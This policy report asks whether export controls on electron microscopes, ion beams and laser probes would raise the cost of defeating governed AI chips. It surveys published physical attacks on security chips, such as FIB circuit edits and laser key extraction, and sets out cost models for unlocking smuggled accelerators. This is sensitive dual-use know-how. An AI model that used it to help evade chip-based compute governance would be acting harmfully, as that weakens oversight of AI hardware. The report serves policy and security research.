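# Export controls on failure-analysis equipment and the cost of defeating governed AI chips

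## Governed AI chips, the tools that can open them, and export controls

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor specialised for training and running AI models) with built-in hardware or firmware, called a hardware-enabled mechanism, that reports on how its owner uses it or restricts that use. The idea attracts governments because computing power, unlike data or algorithms, comes from physical objects that only a few companies make. Its weakness is that the owner has physical access to the chip and can tamper with it. Chipmakers have long used electron microscopes, ion beams and lasers for failure analysis, which means finding out why a chip is faulty. The same instruments can extract a secret from a working chip or rewire it. A government that wanted to protect governed chips from tampering could therefore restrict exports of these instruments, in the hope of making such attacks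 much more expensive.

### Two mechanisms and their likely attacker

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location verification, in which a chip gives evidence of where it is, and offline licensing, in which a chip computes only while it holds a valid licence.

A server at a known place, called a "landmark", can verify a chip's location by timing its reply. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within *t* seconds is within *ct*/2 of the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower and less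 direct, which makes the estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

An owner can delay the chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. To make a smuggled chip appear to still be in its approved data centre, the owner needs a copy of its key on another computer near the landmark. The chip must also still work after the key is copied, because it was smuggled for its computing power.

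Defeating a chip that needs a licence to run requires a different attack. The chip stores the licensing authority's public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The authority signs a short message that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a quantity of computation. Circuits in the chip check the signature, keep count, and halt the work when the allowance runs out. The authority's private key never enters the chip, so reading the chip's contents would not let an attacker sign new licences. The attacker has to change the stored public key, the counter, or the connection that carries the result of the check.

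Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) combine both mechanisms in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a design for ARIA, a British research funder. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues think some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

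They design against attacks by states because the owner may be a state or may be working for one. Most computer owners want their machine's defences to hold, but the owner of a governed chip may want them to fail. That owner can buy spare chips to practise on and destroy, and can work unobserved for months. O'Gara and colleagues likewise call for protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states. The motive already exists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

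### Where governed chips stand in late 2026

Data-centre chips already have some of the features a governed chip would need, such as confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware and lets a chip prove some facts about itself. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for checking the location and identity of its products. It gave no start date. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers agree to run, and Nvidia backs it with inspections at their sites, so it falls some way short of a rule enforced by the chip itself.

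Nvidia has resisted going further, declaring in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements.

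The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would write tracking into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. In July, Senate negotiators added it to their draft of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the three measures needed, gave it on 3 December. The Chip Security Act was still not law on 4 December, because congressional leaders had not released the defence package and neither chamber had voted on it.

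*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, so that someone can reliably check whether the chip has been diverted. The final wording may differ. The definition includes periodic on-site audits and attestations by a trusted company as well as location checks by ping, so Commerce could meet the requirement without any built-in feature. The amendment also explicitly does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or, for location checks, physical changes to hardware. A chip that complied with this law in 2027 might therefore contain no mechanism that could be disabled with an ion beam.

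Two later provisions deal more directly with attacks. Commerce could require companies to report evidence of tampering, and within two years it would have to assess stronger mechanisms and estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale". It could then take up to two more years to require those mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal experience, compares these deadlines with the 2025 draft, which allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms and one year for the assessment. If the bill becomes law this winter, the stronger mechanisms may not be required until around the end of 2030, and Commerce may decide against them.

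### The tools that open a chip

Work on a finished chip starts with sample preparation. Technicians remove the cooler and packaging with acid, plasma or a mill, then grind the silicon thinner or strip the chip's layers one at a time. AI accelerators usually sit face down on their base, so the back of the silicon lies just beneath the cooler and an attacker can reach it without digging through the wiring.

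A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a focused beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It resolves details of about a nanometre, much finer than an ordinary light microscope can. An attacker can photograph each stripped layer of a chip and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures to find where a key or licence check is. This destroys the chip, but the resulting map applies to every chip of the same design.

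A focused ion beam (FIB) uses ions, usually gallium, which are much heavier than electrons and knock atoms out of whatever they hit, so it can cut a wire. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam deposits metal or insulator where it lands, so it can also join two wires. Engineers call this circuit edit and use it to test a correction before paying for a new production run. An attacker might use it to disconnect a tamper sensor, or to fix the output of a licence check permanently at "valid". The attacker must hit the right connection without damaging its neighbours, keep the chip working, and repeat the process on every chip. Dual-beam tools combine a FIB with an SEM in one machine, so the operator can watch the cut in progress.

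Optical probing works because silicon lets near-infrared light through. The operator shines a laser through the back of a running chip onto a transistor, and the reflection varies slightly with the voltage there, which reveals the signal without contact. Related instruments collect the faint light that transistors emit as they switch. Optical probing is the natural way to read a key while the chip is using it. Its resolution is limited, however, because even with special lenses the laser spot is roughly 200 nanometres across, which covers many transistors in the newest process nodes (generations of chip manufacturing).

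In nanoprobing, an operator lowers extremely fine needles onto the contacts of single transistors inside an SEM and measures the transistors electrically. The operator has to strip the overlying layers first, so the method is better suited to studying a sample that can be destroyed than to converting many chips that must keep working.

All of these tools serve invasive attacks, which open the package and read or alter the silicon. A board-level attack instead targets the circuitry around the silicon: the power supply, the memory connections, or the separate component that stores the firmware. It uses ordinary electronics equipment, which controls on microscopes would not make scarcer. Restricting failure-analysis tools can raise an attacker's costs only where the designers have already closed the cheaper routes through the board and the software.

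### Three kinds of export control

Under list-based controls, a government publishes a list of goods by technical description and requires a licence to ship them to certain destinations. In the United States, the Commerce Department maintains the list and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters find a list easy to apply because they need only know what they are selling and where it is going. Writing the entries is harder, since an entry for ion-beam tools, for example, would need a measurable threshold, such as beam size, that covers the machines suited to the newest chips and excludes the rest. The list already covers some scanning electron microscopes (SEMs).

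End-use controls require an exporter to get a licence, even for an unlisted item, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer will put it to a forbidden use. American rules apply these controls to nuclear weapons and missiles and, since October 2022, to the making of advanced chips in China. With failure-analysis equipment, it is hard to tell at the point of sale what the buyer will use it for. A laboratory that looks for faults in memory chips can use the same machine to attack a governed chip, and the seller would have no reason to suspect it.

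End-user controls restrict sales to particular buyers. The best-known American example is the Entity List, which names organisations that may receive American goods only under licence. For some of these organisations, a foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad with US technology, which can include Japanese or German tools. End-user controls are well suited to a known state laboratory, but they can fail if officials don't know the laboratory's name, if someone buys the machine for it through a front company, or if someone lends it time on a university's instrument.

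### The proposal and its difficulties

The case for controlling these tools is that few companies make machines precise enough to attack the newest chips. Designers build AI accelerators on leading process nodes, where the finest wires are only tens of nanometres apart, and an attacker who wants to cut one wire without touching the next needs the best machines on the market. The main makers are Thermo Fisher Scientific in the United States, Zeiss in Germany, Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL in Japan, and Tescan in the Czech Republic, all under the jurisdiction of the United States or its allies. The machines are also hard to copy because they combine beam optics, vacuum, gas chemistry, vibration control and software. They need skilled maintenance and spare parts, so an export ban that covered servicing would also affect tools already delivered.

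Export controls on failure-analysis equipment would be more than a nuisance if an attacker had to repeat the work on every chip. That would be the case if each chip had its own key and licence check, and no shared flaw let the attacker break them all at once. The attacker would need to map the circuit only once, but would still need machine time for each chip, and the cost of that time would rise as machines became scarcer. A state could afford to open ten chips whatever the price, but it might not find enough machines to open a hundred thousand.

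Searches up to December 2026 found no study that develops this proposal into a detailed policy or tests it. O'Gara and colleagues want chips that resist tampering, Huizenga's text would have Commerce estimate the cost of tampering, and the MATCH Act, in Faisal's account, concerns chipmaking equipment from suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. None of these tries to protect governed chips by restricting attackers' access to instruments.

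Five objections stand in its way:

- Chinese factories and laboratories already own a large installed base of these tools, which a ban on new sales would leave in place.
- Dealers trade refurbished machines internationally, so a buyer who cannot get a new one may get a used one.
- Chipmakers everywhere depend on the same instruments, as do universities and materials laboratories, and a control wide enough to stop a state laboratory would hit a great many harmless customers.
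- Chinese firms already make electron microscopes, and a ban would hand them a protected market in which to learn to make the rest (domestic substitution).
- Older tools may be enough, because the connection that matters may run through the upper layers of the chip, where the wires are far wider than at the bottom.

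## What cost calculations say about scarcer tools

An attacker pays some of the cost of defeating governed chips once, and the rest again for every chip. A short formula keeps the two apart:

cost per defeated chip = *F*/*N* + (*h*·*r* + *w* + (1 − *p*)·*V*)/*p*

*F* is the one-time cost of mapping the chip, finding a weakness and practising on samples, spread over the *N* chips defeated. The terms after the first plus sign are the per-chip cost. Each attempt takes *h* tool-hours at *r* dollars an hour, plus *w* dollars of labour. A share *p* of attempts succeeds, so each success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. That includes (1 − *p*)/*p* failures, each of which ruins a chip worth *V*.

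An export control can affect *F*, *r* and *p*. Smuggled machines cost more, which raises *F*. An hour on a scarce machine costs more or displaces more valuable work, which raises *r*. An attacker left with older, less precise machines will probably ruin more chips, which lowers *p*. The chip's designers have much more influence than exporters over *h* and over whether one break works on every chip.

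### A worked example

The values used here are assumptions, because nobody has published measured ones for a governed AI chip. In this example, a state laboratory wants to defeat 100,000 chips, and an hour on a suitable machine costs it $250. That figure is plausible even if the laboratory owns its machines, because a $5 million machine run for 6,000 hours a year over five years costs about $167 an hour before maintenance and staff.

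Suppose first that all the chips share a weakness. The laboratory spends 2,000 tool-hours finding it and can then open every chip without further tool work. The tool time costs $500,000, or $5 a chip, and would cost $25 a chip if an export control raised the price of a tool-hour fivefold. One machine could do the work in four months, so a shortage of machines would cause little delay.

Now suppose that every chip needs 10 tool-hours of its own and that no attempt fails. The cost is $2,500 a chip, or $12,500 if the hourly price rises fivefold. The job needs a million tool-hours, enough to occupy about 167 machines for a year.

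Some attempts will fail, though, and the cost of failure depends on what a chip is worth. Nvidia publishes no price list for its data-centre chips. One public estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. Those prices may include a smuggler's premium, so the example uses a more cautious $30,000. With the hourly price unchanged, the cost per defeated chip is about $6,100 if 90% of attempts succeed and $35,000 if half do.

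| Tool work | Attempts that succeed | Cost per defeated chip at $250 an hour | Cost at $1,250 an hour | Machines needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, once | all | $5 | $25 | 1 |
| 10 hours per chip | all | $2,500 | $12,500 | 167 |
| 10 hours per chip | 90% | $6,100 | $17,200 | 185 |
| 10 hours per chip | 50% | $35,000 | $55,000 | 333 |

The fivefold price rise multiplies the total cost by five only if the attacker pays for nothing but tool time. It multiplies the total by 2.8 at a 90% success rate, and by only 1.6 at 50%, because most of the money then goes on ruined chips. A control that lowered the success rate from 90% to 50% would raise the cost almost sixfold, even if the hourly price stayed the same. So denying attackers the most precise machines may be more useful than making all ion beams more expensive, provided the attack needs that precision.

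If fewer than about 54% of attempts succeed, unlocking a chip costs more than the chip itself. A state might still do it, because buying another governed chip would not help. Unlocking should instead be compared with the best ungoverned computing the state could get, such as weaker chips made at home. A state that badly wanted the extra performance might pay well over $30,000 for it.

Scarcer tools also cause delays, which the formula leaves out. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator is useful for about three years. If all 100,000 chips arrive at once and 167 machines process them in a year, the average chip waits six months, a sixth of its useful life. If a chip loses value evenly over its useful life, that wait costs about $5,000, or twice the price of the tool time. With 50 machines, the queue would last more than three years, and the last chips would be obsolete before they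 were processed. An attacker who received the chips gradually would lose less.

### Published estimates

The most specific published figure comes from a LessWrong comment by a user posting as jonathan h, who estimated that modifying a chip with a focused ion beam would probably cost under $1,000. He based this on the $100 to $350 an hour that university laboratories charge for the machine, and wrote that a single edit takes less than an hour and that preparing one chip takes about a day of other work. At one edit per chip, 100,000 chips would need at most 100,000 tool-hours, which 17 machines could supply in a year.

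The estimate has several weaknesses. Its preparation time comes from an attack on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a far simpler chip than an AI accelerator, and the attackers read the chip's memory without changing its circuits. When another contributor raised this, jonathan h agreed but stood by the figure because the same machine does both jobs. He also placed Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, on a "3 nm" process, but TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-generation process. His spacings match those that *TEE Chip Attacks*, an undated note on the cost of opening secure processors, quotes from an industry roadmap for 3 nm. This mistake matters little, since the H100's features are slightly larger than he supposed and so slightly easier to edit.

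The bigger gap is the missing success rate. If an attempt costs $1,000 and puts a $30,000 chip at risk, the cost per defeated chip is about $4,400 when 90% of attempts succeed and $32,000 when half do. He has also recruited for TamperSec, a company that makes secure enclosures for AI hardware and would gain if buyers thought attacks were cheap. He promised more accurate numbers within two or three months from a research project he was mentoring, but searches up to December 2026 found no such paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford paper on monitoring data centres, cites only TamperSec's website.

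Other figures are much higher. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, puts ion-beam attacks at $100,000 or more, notes that they also need specialist expertise, and lists no publicly disclosed ion-beam attack on a phone's main processor. *TEE Chip Attacks* gives a guess of about $1 million, based on the price of an ion-beam machine and the likely cost of a team of experts. Its author knew of no report of a chip attack that included the cost.

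These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they cover different things. The $100,000 and $1 million figures are the cost of getting started, with a machine and people who can use it. The $1,000 figure is the price of one more edit on someone else's machine. For an attacker who wants the secret in a single chip, $1 million is roughly the whole cost. For an attacker who wants 100,000 chips, that $1 million adds only $10 per chip, and the total depends mainly on the cost of the work on each chip.

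*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from jonathan h. It sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups could also use openly sold equipment to infer a chip's keys from its power use, or to disturb its voltage so that a check fails. Only states with failure-analysis laboratories could realistically edit circuits, and editing thousands of chips one by one would be "economically implausible" for them.

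The paper gives no calculation for that phrase, and the worked example does not support it. At 10 tool-hours a chip and no failures, a state would spend $250 million on tool time to free chips worth $3 billion. Governments pay far more than that for computing power. The judgement becomes reasonable if many attempts fail or if each chip needs many edits, and both depend on how the chip is built. The same paper describes a backdoor, inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, as the more serious threat from states. A backdoor is a one-time cost that unlocks every chip in a production run, and a shortage of microscopes would not prevent it.

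Petrie and Aarne (2025) give no dollar figure in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical volume of the proposal to seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures. They think that states can probably break the best enclosures now available, but they find it difficult to estimate what each further device would cost. They write that whether physical attacks can scale depends on the success rate (*p* in the formula), the availability of equipment (the supply of machines behind *r*), and the time and cost of each modification (*h* and *w*). They add that stealing data may require opening one device, while escaping a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions.

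The literature describes the success rate only qualitatively. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, notes that modern chips have dense, multi-layer packaging, and that opening one carries "a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon". It treats such attacks as outside the protection confidential computing is meant to give. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a related 2024 finding by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines. A high failure rate on today's chips would therefore be a by-product of their packaging, and a determined laboratory could reduce it with practice.

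### How chip design decides which costs repeat

The simplest way to keep an attack from spreading is to give every chip a different secret. *TEE Chip Attacks* describes a compromise in Intel's patents for SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. Each processor holds its own keys in fuses large enough to read fairly easily with a good microscope. Intel's design encrypts those keys with a "global wrapping key" built into much finer circuitry, but that key is identical in every chip made from the same mask (the template used to print the circuit). An attacker would pay only once for the hard job of recovering the global key, and then would only need to do the easier job of reading each processor's fuses. Intel's shipped products may differ from its patents.

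Reading fuses usually destroys the processor, so the method is useless to a smuggler who needs a working chip as well as its location key. A designer can use this as part of the defence by storing the secret where nobody can reach it without destroying the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a mesh of fine conductors in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors could detect radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery would keep them running while the chip is unplugged. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it could destroy the chip, so the attacker would lose one with each detected attempt. It could do this by discharging capacitors into the chip, permanently changing thousands of memory cells that the chip needs in order to work, or igniting a thin reactive layer on its surface.

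A control on ion-beam machines would do little to protect the enclosure itself, because they are not the obvious tool for getting through its wall. The control would matter at the next stage, if the attacker still had to alter circuits on the chip inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining an enclosure with protection on the chip, because the on-chip protection would probably force an attacker to use something like an ion-beam machine, and the enclosure would make it harder to bring that machine to the chip.

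A large enclosure is easier to design and install than a small one, but it is also cheaper to defeat per chip because opening it frees every chip inside. If one enclosure surrounded a rack of 72 accelerators, the size of a current Nvidia system, a $100,000 break-in would cost about $1,400 a chip.

Another design derives a secret key from the wall's own physical irregularities, so that any damage to the wall destroys the key and the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. But all the chips may need the same firmware, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker has to get an unencrypted copy only once, perhaps from a single disloyal employee at the manufacturer. The attacker would then pay a small one-time cost instead of what seemed to be a cost for every chip.

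Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead tries to make the number of edits per chip as large as possible. He would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block would run its own offline licensing and accept a licence only if the regulator had signed it for a random number the block had just generated. The block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When it runs out, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

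A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks separately without damaging the circuits packed around them.

Take a chip with 1,000 blocks and suppose that each edit takes six minutes. One chip then needs 100 tool-hours, which cost $25,000 at the original hourly price. The effect on the success rate is much larger. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At 99% per edit, it is about one in 23,000. Even at 99.9%, tool time and ruined chips together cost about $120,000 per working chip. The main adversary Petrie considers, a covert project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, could afford at most $100,000 per chip.

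Those numbers apply only to an attacker who has to make the edits. If every block had the same logical flaw, or if some route through the chip avoided all the blocks, the attacker would not need an ion beam. Petrie therefore proposes using several independently designed types of block and auditing the chip's layout. No existing chip has the blocks, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that 40,000 transistors are unlikely to leave enough room for defences against voltage tampering and power analysis, which take up a good deal of space in payment terminals and smart cards.

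The rule a chip enforces also affects how many chips an attacker must open. O'Gara and colleagues consider a limit on how many accelerators can work together at high speed. An attacker might compromise a few and use them as bridges to pass partial results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If one chip in a hundred has to act as a bridge and each bridge costs $12,500 to open, the attack adds only $125 for each chip in use, so even a severe shortage of tools would hardly matter.

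### Better design compared with scarcer tools

In the worked example, exploiting a weakness that all chips share costs the attacker $5 per chip, while an attack that needs 10 tool-hours on each chip costs $2,500 per chip. A fivefold rise in tool prices adds $20 to the first cost and $10,000 to the second. The control raises the per-chip cost by the increase in the hourly tool price, multiplied by *h* and divided by *p*. This added cost is zero if the chip needs no tool work of its own, and it grows as the designers make that work longer or less reliable.

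From the same starting point, chip design can also raise the cost of defeating a chip more than a plausible export control can. Suppose 90% of attempts on an unprotected chip succeed, and an enclosure detects four in ten of the attempts that would have worked and destroys the chip. The success rate falls to 54%, and the cost per defeated chip rises from about $6,100 to about $30,200. A control that affected only tool prices would have to raise them almost tenfold to have the same effect.

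Destroying the chip may itself be cheap. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas conference presentation, describes tests of commercial detonators costing about $9 each on an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100. A detonator placed on top of the cooler did no damage, but one placed in a hole drilled through the cooler pulverised the chip. Anyone selling such a device would need permits to store, ship and install explosives. The detonator also works only if a sensor detects the attack, and a state laboratory would focus on defeating the sensors.

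Petrie and Aarne guess that a design change that raised costs by 1% to 2% would typically be a significant burden on AI developers, though the threshold might be 5% if regulations required the change. On a $30,000 chip, 1% to 2% is $300 to $600. They also estimate that chips with the new hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. A government could restrict microscopes much sooner, but the restriction would protect little until those chips were in use. In the meantime, a state that expected to need the tools could buy them elsewhere or learn to make them. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper, so a control would raise their price only if it more than offset that decline.

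*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models actors who weigh the value of a dangerous AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, change the decision only for actors who were close to indifferent, and they delay the capability's spread without containing it permanently. The study is about AI capabilities, but the same logic applies to chip tampering. A smuggling ring that resells unlocked chips would be close to indifferent, and an extra $10,000 a chip might ruin its business. A state that wants 100,000 chips for strategic reasons would probably go ahead unless it could not buy the machines at all.

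### What measurement would add

The formula shows which changes matter and roughly where a control stops mattering, and both results hold over a wide range of inputs. The fivefold rise in the attacker's costs is an assumption, so the formula can't show that a control would cause it. The formula also can't determine whether a governed chip would take 10 tool-hours or 100. Times from real attacks on other chips help with that estimate, but those attacks were mostly on smaller and older targets.

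To produce the cost estimate that the Huizenga amendment calls for, the Commerce Department could measure some of the inputs directly by commissioning a laboratory to attack some chips. Thirty chips would cost about $900,000 at $30,000 each. If 24 of the 30 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 61% to 92%. At 10 tool-hours a chip and $250 an hour, the cost per defeated chip would be between $5,300 and $23,000. The laboratory could also get the tool-hours from its machine logs, and it could repeat the test on an older ion-beam machine to find out how much precision the attack needs.

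## What published attacks show about the tools needed

Nobody has published a test comparing old and new ion-beam machines on an AI accelerator. The next best evidence on whether older tools are enough is the record of attacks on other chips, which goes back about thirty years. If attackers have managed with old, rented or fairly cheap instruments, a ban on selling new ones would do little to hinder a state laboratory.

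### Smartcards and security chips

Until about 1995, smartcard makers relied on tiny circuits, obscure designs and the difficulty of getting chip-testing tools, according to the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (2020). Executives told him that no customer would pay for serious security before then. In 1986, a salesman had assured him that a smartcard must be secure because the machinery to make one cost $20 million.

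Smartcard protections worked while few people had a reason to attack them. In 1993, broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been receiving from British satellites for years. Nobody in Germany could buy a legal subscription, so students began to look for weaknesses in the subscriber cards, and a black market in forged cards grew. Pirates turned to probing stations, which are microscopes with fine needles that touch the surface of a chip. Anyone can buy one second-hand. By the late 1990s, some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the chips. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so breaking one card was enough to make any number of forgeries.

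The card makers responded with better chips. In 1995 the chipmaker STM ran a sensor line back and forth across the top of its chip, and the chip would overwrite its keys if anyone broke the line. Attackers usually get past such shields with a focused ion beam (FIB). Anderson reports that FIB machines are common in physics and materials laboratories and rent for about $100 an hour. He considers skilled reverse engineers the scarce resource, though firms in China will reconstruct a chip's logic for about 30 cents a gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017), a study of a medical device with a 250 nm chip, also notes that universities rent out ion-beam machines from $50 but that using one takes a lot of training.

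The best-known ion-beam attack on a security chip is Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon SLE66PE, a family of chips used in smartcards and in the modules that protect keys inside PCs. According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), he used an ion-beam workstation and optical and electron microscopes to get past the chip's shield and read almost all of its code. The project took him six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. After that, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours, which would cost about $1,600 at the $250 an hour assumed in the worked example.

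According to IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), four of the six months went to obstacles that arise with any chip below 200 nm, and only about two to the Infineon design itself. The same techniques applied to four competing families of chips. Most of the one-time effort therefore went into know-how that an attacker can reuse on the next target and that export controls cannot take away.

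Tarnovsky had advantages that an attacker on an AI accelerator would lack. IOActive points out that the Infineon design derived from a 600 nm version of about 1998 and that opening the shield carried no penalty. He also bought his practice chips in bulk for pennies each. An attacker who ruined 50 accelerators at $30,000 each while learning would spend $1.5 million, which is several times Tarnovsky's whole budget but easily affordable for a state.

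Tarnovsky attacked the chip from the front, where the wiring is. He later co-authored *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (Helfmeier, Nedospasov et al., 2013), which describes ion-beam edits made from the back. His co-author Dmitry Nedospasov, speaking as nedos, said in *Security of the IC Backside*, a talk at a hackers' congress, that attacks from the back bypass every countermeasure on the device, can reach all its signals, and would also work on smartphone processors. The summary of his talk gives no times or costs, so it is better evidence of what these attacks can reach than of what they cost. The back is also the easier side to reach on an AI accelerator.

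Older methods have lasted surprisingly long. *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a 2013 talk by Infineon employees Janke and Laackmann on 25 years of smartcard attacks, describes needle stations that touch signals directly on chips below 65 nm, typically with five needles at once.

### Reading keys with light

Optical attacks matter to this proposal because they can leave the chip working. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) attacked a 28 nm programmable chip, whose circuits the customer configures by loading a file. The manufacturer protects that file with encryption, and the chip decrypts it internally. The researchers read the decrypted contents through the back of the silicon, without polishing or other preparation, using a microscope that chip designers use for debugging. The analysis took less than ten working days and needed an optical resolution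 of only about 1 micrometre, some 35 times coarser than the 28 nm in the process node's name.

A year later the same Berlin group extracted the key itself from a 20 nm Xilinx chip. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a Phemos-1000, a laser-scanning microscope from the Japanese company Hamamatsu. Such a microscope costs roughly $500,000 to $1 million. The laser slightly warms the memory that holds the key, which changes the current the memory draws in a way that depends on the stored bits. The researchers needed about seven hours to find the memory and work out its layout. Reading a 256-bit key then took less than 15 minutes, and their software made no errors on seven test keys. The chip was switched off apart from its backup battery, so none of its defences could react.

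Someone faking the location of a smuggled AI chip needs both a copy of the key and a chip that still runs. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 chips would take 25,000 tool-hours, which five machines could supply in a year. The tool time would cost about $63 a chip, or $313 if an export control raised the hourly price fivefold. Neither cost would deter anyone who had paid $30,000 for the chip. A control that covered only electron and ion beams would also not apply to this instrument, which is an optical microscope.

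However, the result depends on how the chip stores its key. Xilinx put this key in a separate memory with its own battery, which gave the attackers a very clean signal. Lohrke and colleagues expect that ordinary on-chip memory, which shares its power supply with the circuits around it, would take more measurements. They also designed a low-cost protective circuit, and a prototype defeated their attack, so a designer who knows about the problem can probably avoid it.

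Optical probing has reached finer chips since then. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) used a newer Hamamatsu model, the PHEMOS-X, on a programmable chip from AMD. The chip has three 16 nm dies side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them and is made on a much older 65 nm process. To prepare the chip, the team only had to remove the cooler and prise off the lid. Within a couple of hours they could locate the circuits that drive signals from one die to the next, and they read individual data lines. They could also read signals inside a die, but finding the right spot took more effort and the signal was noisier. The team chose the signals they were reading, so the experiment shows that data on the wires can be read but does not demonstrate the theft of a secret.

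### The RP2350

Raspberry Pi offered the public a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350, a cheap 40 nm microcontroller. The secret is stored in antifuses, memory cells that the owner programs by permanently breaking down a thin insulating layer. Vendors had claimed for years that nobody could read such cells by physical means.

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes reading antifuse memory with an FEI Strata 235, a dual-beam model from the early 2000s. Under the ion beam, programmed cells looked brighter than blank ones. Working out the memory's layout took about three days and two test chips. Each new target then needs a day of preparation and a few hours on the machine. The University of Washington charges commercial users $200 an hour for an ion-beam machine, and $165 more for staff assistance.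 Zonenberg and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that a few thousand dollars of ion-beam time "goes a long way".

The researchers also estimated that cutting out each cell and imaging it in a transmission electron microscope would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Their new method cost roughly a hundredth as much. The saving came from a better technique, which equipment export controls cannot restrict, used on a machine about twenty years behind the state of the art.

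The attack shows only whether at least one cell in each pair is programmed, so it recovers a whole key only where the neighbouring cells are blank. The researchers think they often are. The attack also destroys the chip, so it could serve a thief who wants firmware but not a smuggler who wants computing power.

*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes an attack on a revised version of the same chip that did not destroy it. Plin, an intern at the French security company Ledger, used a sensitive infrared camera to find roughly where the chip controls its debugging access, then used a laser to change the setting. The setup cost about $250,000. The camera work took about 55 hours and narrowed the search enough that the decisive laser scan covered only 0.006% of the chip's logic. With debugging switched back on, Plin recovered a 128-bit test secret.

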